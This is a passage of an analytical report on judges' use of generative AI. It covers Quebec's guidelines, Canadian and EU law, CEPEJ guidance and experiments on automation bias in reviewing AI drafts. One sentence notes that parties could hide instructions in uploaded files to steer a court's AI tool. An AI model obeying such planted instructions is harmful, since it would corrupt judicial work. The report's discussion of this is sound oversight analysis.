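- analysing the facts and fitting them into legal categories
- assessing evidence and credibility
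- determining the outcome of a case
- drafting any part of the analysis, the justification or the orders
- finding outside information that could influence the decision, if the parties have had no chance to debate it

The last item covers what LaPaglia suspected of his arbitrator, who seemed to have taken facts about Roblox from outside the evidence. The item on drafting makes Quebec's position clearer than it was in April, when Sheehan relied on a passage from the Canadian Judicial Council that forbids judges to delegate decisions but does not mention writing. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the council's guidelines shape their judges' use of AI.

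The chief justices of Quebec's courts call their guidelines recommendations, both in the text and in their press release, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). Some of the wording is stricter. One section lists uses that are "not recommended", but the next says AI "must not be used" to determine the outcome, evaluate credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. The preamble adds that no judge may delegate any part of the decision.

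These statements are consistent if judges already have a legal duty to decide in person and the guidelines recommend how to fulfil it. On that reading, a judge who has AI draft three paragraphs of reasons departs from a recommendation, but she breaks the law only if she has not made the decision herself. A losing party would probably have to prove more than that she departed from the guidelines. Chubut's highest court took that view of its own directives, which are stricter in form.

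A judge may still use AI for some tasks under strict conditions. She may have it correct, rephrase or translate a text she has written. She may also have it build a chronology from items she has already identified, summarise testimony or a document in purely descriptive terms, or find information in a document she supplies. She must check everything against the source and must not enter confidential or identifying data.

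The guidelines allow judges to use AI to correct the language of texts such as speeches, but not of draft judgments. The most likely reason is secrecy. The guidelines advise judges not to give an AI tool any draft judgment or notes on a pending case, and the courts have no approved, secure tool of their own. If they acquired one, that objection would be much weaker. Even with a secure tool, though, rephrasing could change what a judge decided. If the judge writes that the seller's email "may not have arrived" and the tool changes this to "did not arrive", the ruling will present as a finding something the judge had left in doubt.

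### A witness summary that has to leave something out

Because the guidelines allow descriptive summaries, they have to distinguish describing evidence from judging it. AI may help with *descriptive selection*, which means restating who said or wrote what, and in what order, so that the judge can check it against the source. Only the judge may do *normative selection*, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

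The distinction between describing evidence and judging it works well for single sentences. "The owner testified that she never received the email" describes the evidence, while "the owner was convincing" judges it. The distinction is harder to apply to a summary because a summary has to be shorter than its source.

Suppose the oven dispute has gone to court and the bakery's owner testifies for three hours. The transcript runs to 120 pages, and the judge asks for a two-page summary. On page 14, the owner says she never received an email about a strike. On page 97, while answering a question about something else, she mentions that her nephew reset the mail server in March. The summary includes her statement about the email but omits the server reset.

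Every sentence in this summary is true, in the right order and attributed to the right person, but the summary omits the reset. The reset might explain why the server log has no trace of the seller's email, which would weaken the bakery's best evidence. Leaving it out amounts to deciding that it is irrelevant, and under the guidelines only the judge may decide that.

Any real summary involves choices like this one. The duty to verify does not remove the problem, because comparing the summary with the transcript exposes false statements more easily than missing ones. The judge would find the nephew only by rereading the transcript, so the summary would save her no time. If she heard the owner in person, she may remember the remark, but an arbitrator who decides from documents alone has no such memory.

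The guidelines have a better method for chronologies, in which the judge first identifies the items and the tool then puts them in order. For testimony, she could similarly ask for every passage that mentions the email, the server or notice, with page numbers, and read those passages herself. That would find the passage about the nephew, because her search terms were broad enough. It would be safer to ask for an index of every topic in the transcript. She could then decide whether a one-line entry such as "Nephew resets mail server, p. 97" matters.

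The permission to summarise testimony has little practical value for now. The guidelines advise against giving recordings of hearings to an AI tool until the courts have evaluated one, and the wording may also cover transcripts. Judges also have to vet the parties' documents before uploading them, because someone could hide instructions in a file to steer the tool's answer. According to the checklist attached to the guidelines, the restrictions on data cover almost all material connected with a judge's deliberations.

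### Step 7 of an optional checklist

The checklist has eight steps, and the courts describe it as optional and without normative force. Most of it turns the guidelines into questions. Step 7, on anchoring and independence, asks whether the judge has taken three precautions:

1. She formed her own analysis before consulting the tool.
2. She did not use generated text as the starting point for drafting her analysis or reasons, apart from strictly descriptive material.
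3. She kept a record of her earlier work.

The checklist advises her not to use the tool unless she can confirm all of them. In *P v Q*, the order in which the arbitrators formed their views and read a draft was only evidence of independence. Step 7 treats that order as a voluntary precaution in its own right.

Oddly, the courts put this advice in an annex that judges may ignore. Step 7 refers back to the section on mandatory conditions, but none of the five conditions concerns the order of work. They require continuous human control, independent verification, no confidential or identifying data, an understanding of the tool's limits, and the ability to explain the result and answer for it. A judge could satisfy all five and still read the tool's analysis before forming her own. Moving the first precaution into the main text would close this gap.

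Step 7 would need narrower wording there, because the checklist applies it even to uses that the guidelines allow. A judge who wants a chronology of a 5,000-page file has not yet formed an analysis, and the chronology is meant to help her form one. Read literally, step 7 would deny her that help when she most needs it. The precaution makes more sense when the AI proposes an answer to a disputed question.

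The courts do not specify what the record should contain or who may see it. Deliberations are secret, so the parties presumably will not see it. But even a private note can help the judge. If she has written that notice must arrive and that she believes the owner, she can later tell whether a tool changed her mind and ask whether it gave her a good reason.

### A judgment with 321 copied paragraphs

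If a Quebec judge ignored the guidelines and had AI write most of a judgment, the losing side would face a strong presumption in the judge's favour. That presumption comes from a case about copying by hand.

*Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), a Supreme Court of Canada case, concerned a boy who suffered permanent brain damage when his mother's uterus ruptured before his birth. The trial judge held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable and awarded 4 million Canadian dollars. He copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's closing submissions without acknowledgement. British Columbia's Court of Appeal sent the case back for a new trial, since the copying left it unconvinced that he had thought through the evidence and the law for himself.

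The Supreme Court disagreed. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) reproduces the main passages of Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin's reasons. Courts presume that a judge "has done her job as she is sworn to do". A party who disputes this needs evidence cogent enough to convince a reasonable person who knows all the circumstances that the judge never really considered the issues or did not reach an impartial decision of her own.

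McLachlin gave examples of evidence that could displace the presumption: missing or unintelligible reasons, a decision issued before the judge received submissions on an important issue, or a judge overheard promising to find for one side whatever the evidence showed. Extensive copying is also evidence, but it is not enough on its own. Failure to name the source does not settle the matter either, because a footnote would not show whether the judge had thought about the passage.

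The trial judge in *Cojocaru* copied 321 paragraphs of his judgment, but it survived largely because of the 47 he did not copy. In those, he rejected some of the family's submissions, discussed several issues, wrote his final conclusions in his own words and changed the amount of damages.

An Alberta case from 2012 had ended differently. A judge dismissed two lawsuits brought by the University of Alberta, and in one judgment he copied 64 of 67 paragraphs from both sides' briefs, according to ABlawg (2012), a University of Calgary blog. The university complained that he had not analysed the issues or given reasons that showed his thinking, and the Alberta Court of Appeal sent the matters back for a new hearing. The share of copied text was higher than in *Cojocaru* (96% compared with 87%), but that difference cannot explain the opposite results. It matters more whether the remaining text shows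 the judge choosing between the arguments.

Although the trial judge in *Cojocaru* was independent, the Supreme Court found serious errors in his treatment of causation and evidence. It dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants, leaving only one doctor liable. An appeal court could correct those errors without deciding how he had written the judgment.

*Cojocaru* should apply fairly directly to AI drafts. Proof that a model wrote 87% of a judgment would raise suspicion, but under McLachlin's test it would not be enough to set the judgment aside. The losing party would look for signs that the judge never engaged with the case, such as a claim in the judgment that the prosecution played footage it never showed.

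Unlike the family's submissions in *Cojocaru*, an AI's draft is not answered by anyone. The defendants had seen the submissions and responded to them, so the judge had an opposing text when he copied. An AI's draft has the advantage of not coming from a party trying to win, but a judge who knows to distrust a party's brief may be less wary of a neutral-looking draft.

In the same month, the English judge Sir Stephen Sedley warned in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013) that information technology had made copying "seductively easy", in a passage a reader quoted under Slaw's article. He thought the main function of a reasoned judgment was to explain to the losing side why it had lost. A chatbot can write a polite explanation whichever side loses, but it is worth little to the loser unless it gives the judge's actual reason.

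### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to the risk of its use. Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) note that such systems are not prohibited but must meet stringent requirements. The category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects, which presumably includes arbitration. The Frankfurt tool that proposes reasoning for airline-passenger judgments would very probably count as high-risk.

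Quebec's guidelines advise against most of what this category describes. The AI Act permits it, and recital 61 explains the limit. AI may support a judge's decision-making power but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves impose duties. The word "final" also leaves open how much of the earlier work a machine may do. A judge who only approves a finished draft has formally made the final decision, but it would be hard to call the process human-driven.

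Article 14 contains the binding rule on oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
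- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This requirement would exclude arbitrators like those in *Sacheri*, who could not examine the lawyer's draft.

But Article 14 concerns what an overseer can do, and a judge may have all these abilities without using them. Suppose a court system gives the judge in the oven dispute a draft ruling for €9,000. She has completed her training, knows about automation bias and can reject the draft with one click. But she has a reason to reject it only if she knows about the mail-server log, and nothing on Article 14's list requires her to open the file. *P v Q* sets a higher standard for arbitrators, who must actually bring independent judgment to the decision.

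The Act also treats language correction differently from the Quebec guidelines. Under Article 6, a system in one of the listed areas can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only improves work a person has already completed. A tool that corrects the grammar of a finished judgment seems to fit that description, provided it does not alter the substance.

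The Act is harder to apply to a judge who uses an ordinary chatbot on her own. It classifies a system by its provider's intended use, and the maker of a general chatbot may never have intended it to help decide lawsuits. A court that adapts such a system for judicial use may take on the provider's duties itself. The consequences are less clear when one judge does so privately, so the Act is better suited to official court software than to a case like Esquel.

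None of the rules on high-risk systems binds courts yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for the systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, European judges have to look mostly to national rules, professional guidance and data protection law.

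### When a score already counts as the decision

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to give her information about her score and to delete some of her data. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to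 refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank, which had formally made the decision, could not explain how the score was calculated.

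The Dutch court in the Yukos case reasoned almost the other way, treating Valasek's drafts as the arbitrators' own because the arbitrators had adopted them. In *SCHUFA*, by contrast, the score counted as a decision even though a bank made the formal decision afterwards. If a judge drew strongly enough on an AI's recommendation, one could argue by analogy that the recommendation was itself the decision and the judge had only passed it on.

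The analogy is limited because *SCHUFA* concerned a number that one company sent to another, whereas an AI draft contains reasons that a judge can check against the file. Article 22 also allows some automated decisions, such as those authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards. The GDPR protects individuals, so an airline passenger could invoke it, but the bakery could not if it were a company.

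The ruling is still useful because it relied on how often loan officers followed the score, so the German court did not have to find out what any one officer had been thinking. A court system could publish how often its judges follow AI drafts. The American Arbitration Association has not published the equivalent figure for its AI Arbitrator. If judges changed the outcome in two drafts out of 10,000, it would be difficult to describe the drafts as mere suggestions. The rate would not show whether the drafts were wrong, since thousands of nearly identical flight-delay claims may all deserve the same answer, but the Court of Justice did not ask whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate either.

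### The Council of Europe's gradual approach

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) adopted its guidelines in December 2025, and they reach beyond the EU. They are not binding, but they give more detail about drafting than the AI Act. CEPEJ approached 43 member states for a survey that October and received answers from 33 respondents, 46% of whom confirmed that their courts used generative AI. They most often mentioned using it for summaries and other editorial help.

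Like Quebec's courts, CEPEJ says that judges should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence, but it reaches a different conclusion about drafts. It proposes that courts introduce AI in phases, starting with administration and moving on to routine orders. In the last phase, AI could produce drafts that incorporate the relevant case law, but only in highly standardised procedures with settled precedents. A judge would still have to analyse the case and approve every output.

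CEPEJ suggests trying this in payment orders, small claims and similar cases where all the evidence is in documents. The oven dispute would not qualify, because the judge has to decide whether to believe the owner. In cases about fundamental rights, children or imprisonment, AI should provide only technical support.

Two of CEPEJ's rules protect judges from pressure. Judges may opt out of receiving AI suggestions, and nobody may require them to justify departing from one. The second rule matters because if a judge had to write a page whenever she disagreed with the system and nothing when she agreed, a busy judge would be tempted to agree to save time.

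CEPEJ also recommends that procedural law determine when courts use an AI system, so that judges do not have to activate it themselves. This would make its use consistent and visible. But a suggestion that appears automatically may reach the judge before she has read anything, which Quebec's step 7 is meant to prevent. A court could follow both texts by hiding the suggestion until she has entered a provisional view.

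| | Quebec guidelines | AI Act | CEPEJ guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Recommendations | Binding; rules for court systems apply from 2 December 2027 | Recommendations |
| AI drafts of reasons | Advised against | Allowed, with human oversight | Possible in standardised cases, after trials |
| Own analysis first | Optional checklist only | Not required | Not required |
| Telling the parties | Not required | Required when a high-risk system helps decide about a person | Parties have a right to know which parts AI assisted |

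### A judge who told the parties

In the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), British tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed his use of AI without being asked. The case involved eleven appeals about tax planning with offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted the tax authority to hand over more documents. McNall granted part of their application on 22 August 2025 and ended his decision with eight paragraphs on AI.

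The judge wrote that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He said that he had not used it for legal research, and that the evaluation of the arguments and the terms of the order were "entirely" his own. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in Britain, but the headline goes further than the judge's account of using AI mainly for summaries.

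McNall said the case was suitable because it raised a discrete procedural question that he could decide on the papers, without assessing anyone's honesty. He also mentioned that the judiciary provides a private version of Microsoft's Copilot, which keeps what judges enter secure. Quebec's judges currently have no equivalent. With one, they could probably produce descriptive summaries like his under their own guidelines.

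McNall disclosed more than he thought he had to, since judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work. The parties learned which task AI had performed, which is roughly what CEPEJ recommends, but they could not tell whether a summary had left out one of their arguments. McNall could have attached the summaries, or sent them to the parties for correction first, as the American Arbitration Association does. That would have been easy with five written submissions, which both sides already had and which contained no secrets of the judge's deliberations.

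General disclosure could also do harm. A losing party may blame the AI for an ordinary defeat, and judges who expect this may prefer to say nothing. A short, specific statement like McNall's seems the best way to address this problem. A standard notice that "AI tools may have assisted the court" would alarm the parties without telling them anything they could check.

### Whether Quebec is too strict

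The best argument for Quebec's approach comes from *Cojocaru*. Courts presume that judges have done their work, and outsiders can rarely prove otherwise. If appeal courts cannot enforce the limits on AI use, the legal system depends on judges to stay well within them. A simple rule against AI-drafted reasons is easier to follow than a standard of sufficient engagement. The rule also preserves the chance that a judge will discover, while writing, that her first view was wrong.

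It also protects judges from their own confidence. Research on automation bias gives some reason to doubt a judge's belief, however sincere, that she reviews every draft critically. A judge who has written her own reasons does not have to rely on that belief.

The main argument against these limits is that slow justice also harms people. CEPEJ lists staff shortages, mass claims, repetitive drafting and delays among the problems courts face. McLachlin defended copying partly because "judges are busy" and the public needs timely decisions. In Frankfurt, saving twenty minutes on each of 12,000 passenger claims would free 4,000 hours a year, more than the working time of two full-time judges. Judges could spend those hours on cases where someone's credibility or liberty is at stake.

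That calculation assumes that checking a draft takes less time than writing one. Quebec's guidelines warn that full verification may cancel out the apparent gain. This is plausible for a contested judgment, where the judge has to read the whole file anyway and then check the draft, but less so for a flight-delay claim with one disputed fact and a settled rule.

Quebec's Superior Court gave 22 volunteer judges a set of specialised AI tools for 98 days and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Of the 19 who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep using the tools and 84% felt that their professional autonomy was intact. The writing assistant accounted for 479 of 893 sessions. Testing found one invented answer, which came from the tool that checks citations.

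The trial does not show that judges could safely use AI to draft reasons, because the rules in the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) prohibited using the tools to draft judgments, interpret texts or summarise long documents. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this is weak evidence that it had no influence, because people often do not notice what has influenced them. The summary of results gives no figure for time saved. The trial does suggest that judges mostly want help with language, so the later rule against using AI to correct the language of draft judgments is a greater loss to them than it might seem.

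The court had started the trial partly because several judges were already using AI privately in 2024. This points to a weakness in the August guidelines, which discourage the most tempting uses but offer no approved tool and do not require disclosure. A judge under pressure could use a commercial chatbot at home without anyone knowing. The Superior Court had concluded that official tools and training were safer than leaving judges to experiment alone, and it planned to make the most popular tools permanent. Quebec's strictness would be easier to defend once those tools were permanent.

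The guidelines also do not mention law clerks. They regulate judges' use of AI but expressly leave judges' working methods alone, so a judge may still ask a clerk for a first draft. If the clerk produces it with a chatbot, as Judge Wingate's clerk did in Mississippi, the judge may be signing AI-drafted reasons without having used AI. The judge has a duty not to delegate the decision, but needs to know where the draft came from to decide how closely to check it. Requiring clerks to disclose this would take little effort.

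A better rule would probably distinguish between types of case, as CEPEJ does. Quebec's advice is sound where the facts are disputed or someone's liberty is at stake, and judges should write their own reasons in those cases. In an undisputed claim for a fixed sum, the reasons may amount to two standard paragraphs, which many courts already copy from a template. A judge would probably learn little by writing them afresh. She would still have to notice when a claim only looks routine, for example because the passenger mentions on the second page of a letter that the airline had already paid.

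## How well people review what a machine has drafted

Quebec's advice against AI-drafted reasons is based partly on doubt that judges review a machine's work as critically as they think they do. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers recommendations that contain known errors. Few such experiments have used judges, and many have used people with no legal training. The experiment closest to ordinary court work used law students and real debt claims from Los Angeles.

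### Debt claims that nobody defends

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the claimant can ask the court for a default judgment. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases. The files average 55 pages, and the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller sum, and 32% needed corrections before judgment.

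The Default Assistant is a tool built with the court's judges and attorneys. For each legal requirement, such as proof of who now owns the debt, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract relevant quotations and tables and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the pages.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. One group saw the tool's recommendations and the other had only the file and a checklist. The researchers compared the students' answers with the majority view of three trained research assistants.

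Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time. They gained most where they had to search many pages for one fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors on the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

### A score that an unread file would match

Accuracy is a poor measure of review when most files are in order. Each group made 1,428 checks, and only 89 concerned a real defect. From the published rates, one can work out roughly how each group went wrong.

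| | Without the tool | With the tool | Approving everything unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88.4% | 93.7% | 93.8% |
| Real defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 | 89 |
| Unfounded objections | about 144 | about 76 | 0 |

A student who marked every requirement "satisfied" without opening a file would have scored as well as the group with the tool. Students who used the tool missed fewer defects and raised about half as many unfounded objections, which is better evidence for it than their scores.

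The improvement was uneven. Students with the tool missed two of the 11 defects serious enough to prevent judgment, while the others missed three. Students with the tool did worse on defects in the debtor's address, missing seven of 19 compared with six for the others. These numbers are too small for a difference of one case to mean much.

The tool's recommendations alone were right 92.7% of the time, and the students who reviewed them raised that by only one percentage point. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the tool's mistakes, although they followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. Catching more than half the mistakes should have added over three and a half points, so the students must have lost much of that gain by overruling correct recommendations.

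### Accepting an answer and drifting towards it

Reviewers show automation bias when they accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. In the oven dispute, the arbitrator shows this bias if a draft awarding €9,000 seems to have dealt with the notice, so she signs it without opening the mail-server log.

Anchoring, by contrast, can affect the arbitrator even after she has read the log and seen that the draft is doubtful, because she may still start her thinking from €9,000. She might then excuse six of the twelve strike days and award €12,000, when she would have awarded €15,000 without seeing the draft. Telling her to check more carefully would not help, because she has already checked.

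*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which both effects may appear. In the first, 150 adults from Spain, nearly all without a legal background, read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. For each case they also saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had in fact written the assessments, making them right in the first two cases and wrong in the last. One group saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and the other saw it afterwards.

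In the last case, 66.2% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong advice. The people who judged first then saw the advice too, and had to confirm or change their answers. After this step, only 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Few people accepted the wrong advice outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with it and 32 gave the right answer. The other 32 chose "medium", halfway between the right answer and the advice, which looks more like anchoring than automation bias. Still, it was reasonable to move towards the advice, because the system had just been right twice and nobody had told the participants how often it erred.

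Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, three of which came with wrong advice. People who judged a case before seeing the advice again gave better initial answers than those who saw the advice first. After seeing it, 31.3% of them were right in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

These results cast some doubt on the "own analysis first" precaution in Quebec's checklist, because judging first improved the first answer but did not reliably protect the final one. Earlier experiments were more favourable to the precaution. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, summarised by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted most accurately whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial when they gave their own estimate before seeing an algorithm's.

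The Spanish participants only had to pick a level of guilt. A judge who has written "I believe the owner, because the log has no trace of the email" can test the draft against that reason, and she might give up her reason less easily. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this by randomly assigning lawyers or judges to see an AI draft before or after forming their own view.

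### Explanations, planted errors and time

An explanation may help a reviewer spot a bad recommendation, or may make the recommendation more persuasive. In earlier research that Worledge and colleagues review, free-form explanations tended to increase reliance on wrong advice, while evidence that people could check reduced it. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students, in which highlighting the relevant passages of a complaint cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. A plausible reason is that highlighting directs readers to the document, which they can skip if they have a summary. The Los Angeles study cannot show how much the citations in its recommendations helped, because no group saw recommendations without them.

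In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of explanation, a chart of an AI system's supposed racial bias. They asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. Each participant worked alone, with simulated AI advice, and with the same kind of advice plus the chart, in varying order. The advice was designed to be right half the time. Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. They agreed with the advice 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it. The difference was not significant, so the chart did not measurably reduce automation bias.

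The paper reports a gain in fairness, but differences in the number of decisions participants made could explain most or all of it. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, ignoring its direction, fell from 26.6 points when working alone to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with the chart. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and a gap measured over fewer decisions is larger by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged this variability not to be significant, but someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time would still show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points.

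So far, researchers have planted errors mainly to measure how well reviewers catch them. Agudo and colleagues could count how often reviewers failed to catch the wrong advice because they had written it themselves. They did not test whether people review more carefully when they expect planted errors, which a court would want to know before adopting the practice.

The effect of time limits is also largely untested. Every student in the Los Angeles study had ten minutes, so the results cannot show how students would do with four. The court rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The unaided students, who had more time and a checklist, caught eight of 11 such defects. Either the extra time or the checklist could explain the difference.

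### What judges did with scores and chatbots

Most research on how judges respond to machine advice concerns risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) surveys this older work. In the first randomised trial in a working court, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the score's recommendation 70% of the time. Their rates of error about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who were not given the score. Effects were also small in laboratory studies, including one in which participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this evidence that judges rely on scores too much, and they cite a study in which the scores' influence declined over time.

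That is only mildly reassuring about drafts, because the survey was designed to exclude AI that generates documents. A judge who receives a score still has to work out her own reasons, whereas she can sign a draft ruling with the reasons already written.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that did give judges a tool that drafts. It randomly assigned 1,559 sitting trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group of 1,197 got JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the course.

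Districts where more judges had the chatbot and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 6.3%, or 1,848 cases a year. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. An AI evaluator compared pairs of judges' opinions from before and after. It rated the later one better in about 59% of pairs for the specifically trained judges and 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the evaluator about as often as with each other.

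About a fifth of the judges' prompts asked JudgeGPT to do something close to deciding, such as assessing the right outcome or writing an order with little input from the judge. The specific training led judges to use the chatbot more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions, where it is more likely to invent an answer.

The experiment is good evidence that judges can work faster with AI, but weak evidence of how well they review its output, because it did not measure how often they caught the chatbot's errors. Reversals on appeal would be only an indirect measure of this, because a losing party may not notice an error or be able to afford an appeal. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet count how many rulings higher courts reversed, and that count may take years.

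### When review adds errors

A simple model helps to show when review makes rulings more accurate. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a share *e* of the machine's drafts reach the wrong result. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong drafts and spoils a share *f* of the right ones, by changing a correct result to an incorrect one. The share of final rulings that are wrong is then:

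*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the wrong drafts she misses, and the second is the right drafts she spoils. If she reviews 1,000 drafts with *e* = 10%, *c* = 30% and *f* = 2%, she corrects 30 of the 100 wrong drafts and misses 70. She also spoils 18 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 88 wrong rulings, so her review lowers the error rate slightly, from 10% to 8.8%. She changes 48 results in all, so she agrees with 95.2% of the drafts.

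Now suppose a better model is wrong only 1% of the time, while the reviewer stays the same. In 1,000 drafts, she corrects three of the ten wrong ones and spoils about 20 of the 990 right ones. The final error rate is 2.68%, compared with 1% if nobody had reviewed the drafts.

Review reduces errors only if she corrects more drafts than she spoils, which requires *e* to be greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*). With these numbers the threshold is 6.25%. The Los Angeles results suggest that a threshold near this level is plausible. The tool was wrong on 7.3% of checks, and the students who used it were wrong on 6.3%. If they corrected half the tool's mistakes, they must have spoiled nearly 3% of its correct answers. At those rates, their review would stop improving accuracy once the tool's error rate fell to a little over 5%.

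### What an agreement rate can hide

A high agreement rate proves neither that the drafts are good nor that the review is careless, since the model produces the same rate in each of the first three rows below.

| Wrong drafts | Corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Agreement | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 95.2% | 8.8% |
| 4.8% | 100% | 0% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 30% | 16% | 0% | 95.2% | 25.2% |
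| 1% | 30% | 2% | 97.7% | 2.7% |

The second row shows a perfect reviewer checking good drafts, and the third shows a careless reviewer who lets the wrong result through in a quarter of all cases. An outsider who knew only the agreement rate could not tell the two reviewers apart.

Agudo and colleagues cite a real case from Catalonia, where officials disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a program that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The officials probably didn't know this, and they couldn't have learned it from the agreement rate.

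To measure how well its human arbitrators review the AI's drafts, the American Arbitration Association would need to estimate *c* and *f* separately. It could, for example, mix drafts with planted errors and drafts known to be right into a reviewer's training. It would need many such drafts, because if a reviewer caught six errors out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Old cases would be safer than live ones, where a missed planted error could end up in an award.

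The method works only where people can agree on the right result, as they usually can for a flight-delay claim with a settled rule. There may also be a right answer about whether the bakery's owner is telling the truth, but nobody can look it up to score the arbitrator.

### If the drafts keep getting better

As models improve, *e* falls and a reviewer has fewer errors to correct, but the remaining errors may be harder to find. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), Polish examiners warned that the "deceptive fluency" of AI answers to a judicial exam could fool inexperienced lawyers. The answers came from models that are now out of date, and the examiners easily recognized them as failing. If a better model made one subtle mistake in a hundred sound drafts, a reviewer would find it harder to catch.

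If accuracy were all that mattered, the best reviewer of a very good system might be someone who never changes anything. Her *c* and *f* would both be zero, so at *e* = 1% her final error rate would be 1%, compared with 2.68% for the careful reviewer.

There are replies to this within the accuracy argument. The model counts all errors equally, but a missed defect in a debt case can cost someone part of their wages, while an unfounded objection may only make a debt buyer file again. A court might reasonably accept several unfounded objections to avoid one missed defect. The model also treats each error separately, but if a system misreads the same rule in thousands of airline claims, a reviewer who notices it once can have all of them corrected. A court could also lower *f* by having reviewers recheck the source before overruling a draft, although too much extra work might discourage them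 from correcting wrong drafts.

These replies get weaker as the error rate *e* approaches zero. The arguments from authority and accountability don't depend on the error rate, so the duty to decide in person and answer for the ruling applies however good the drafts are.

People seem to care about human involvement in a decision apart from its accuracy. In two experiments, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 participants evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw machine decisions as less fair than human ones, but at least part of that gap closed when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This is a reason to keep a human in charge, but the public may then credit a ruling with human judgment that the reviewer never exercised. The experiments measured how fair the procedures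 seemed, not how carefully anyone reviewed the recommendation.

### From short tasks to a judge's desk

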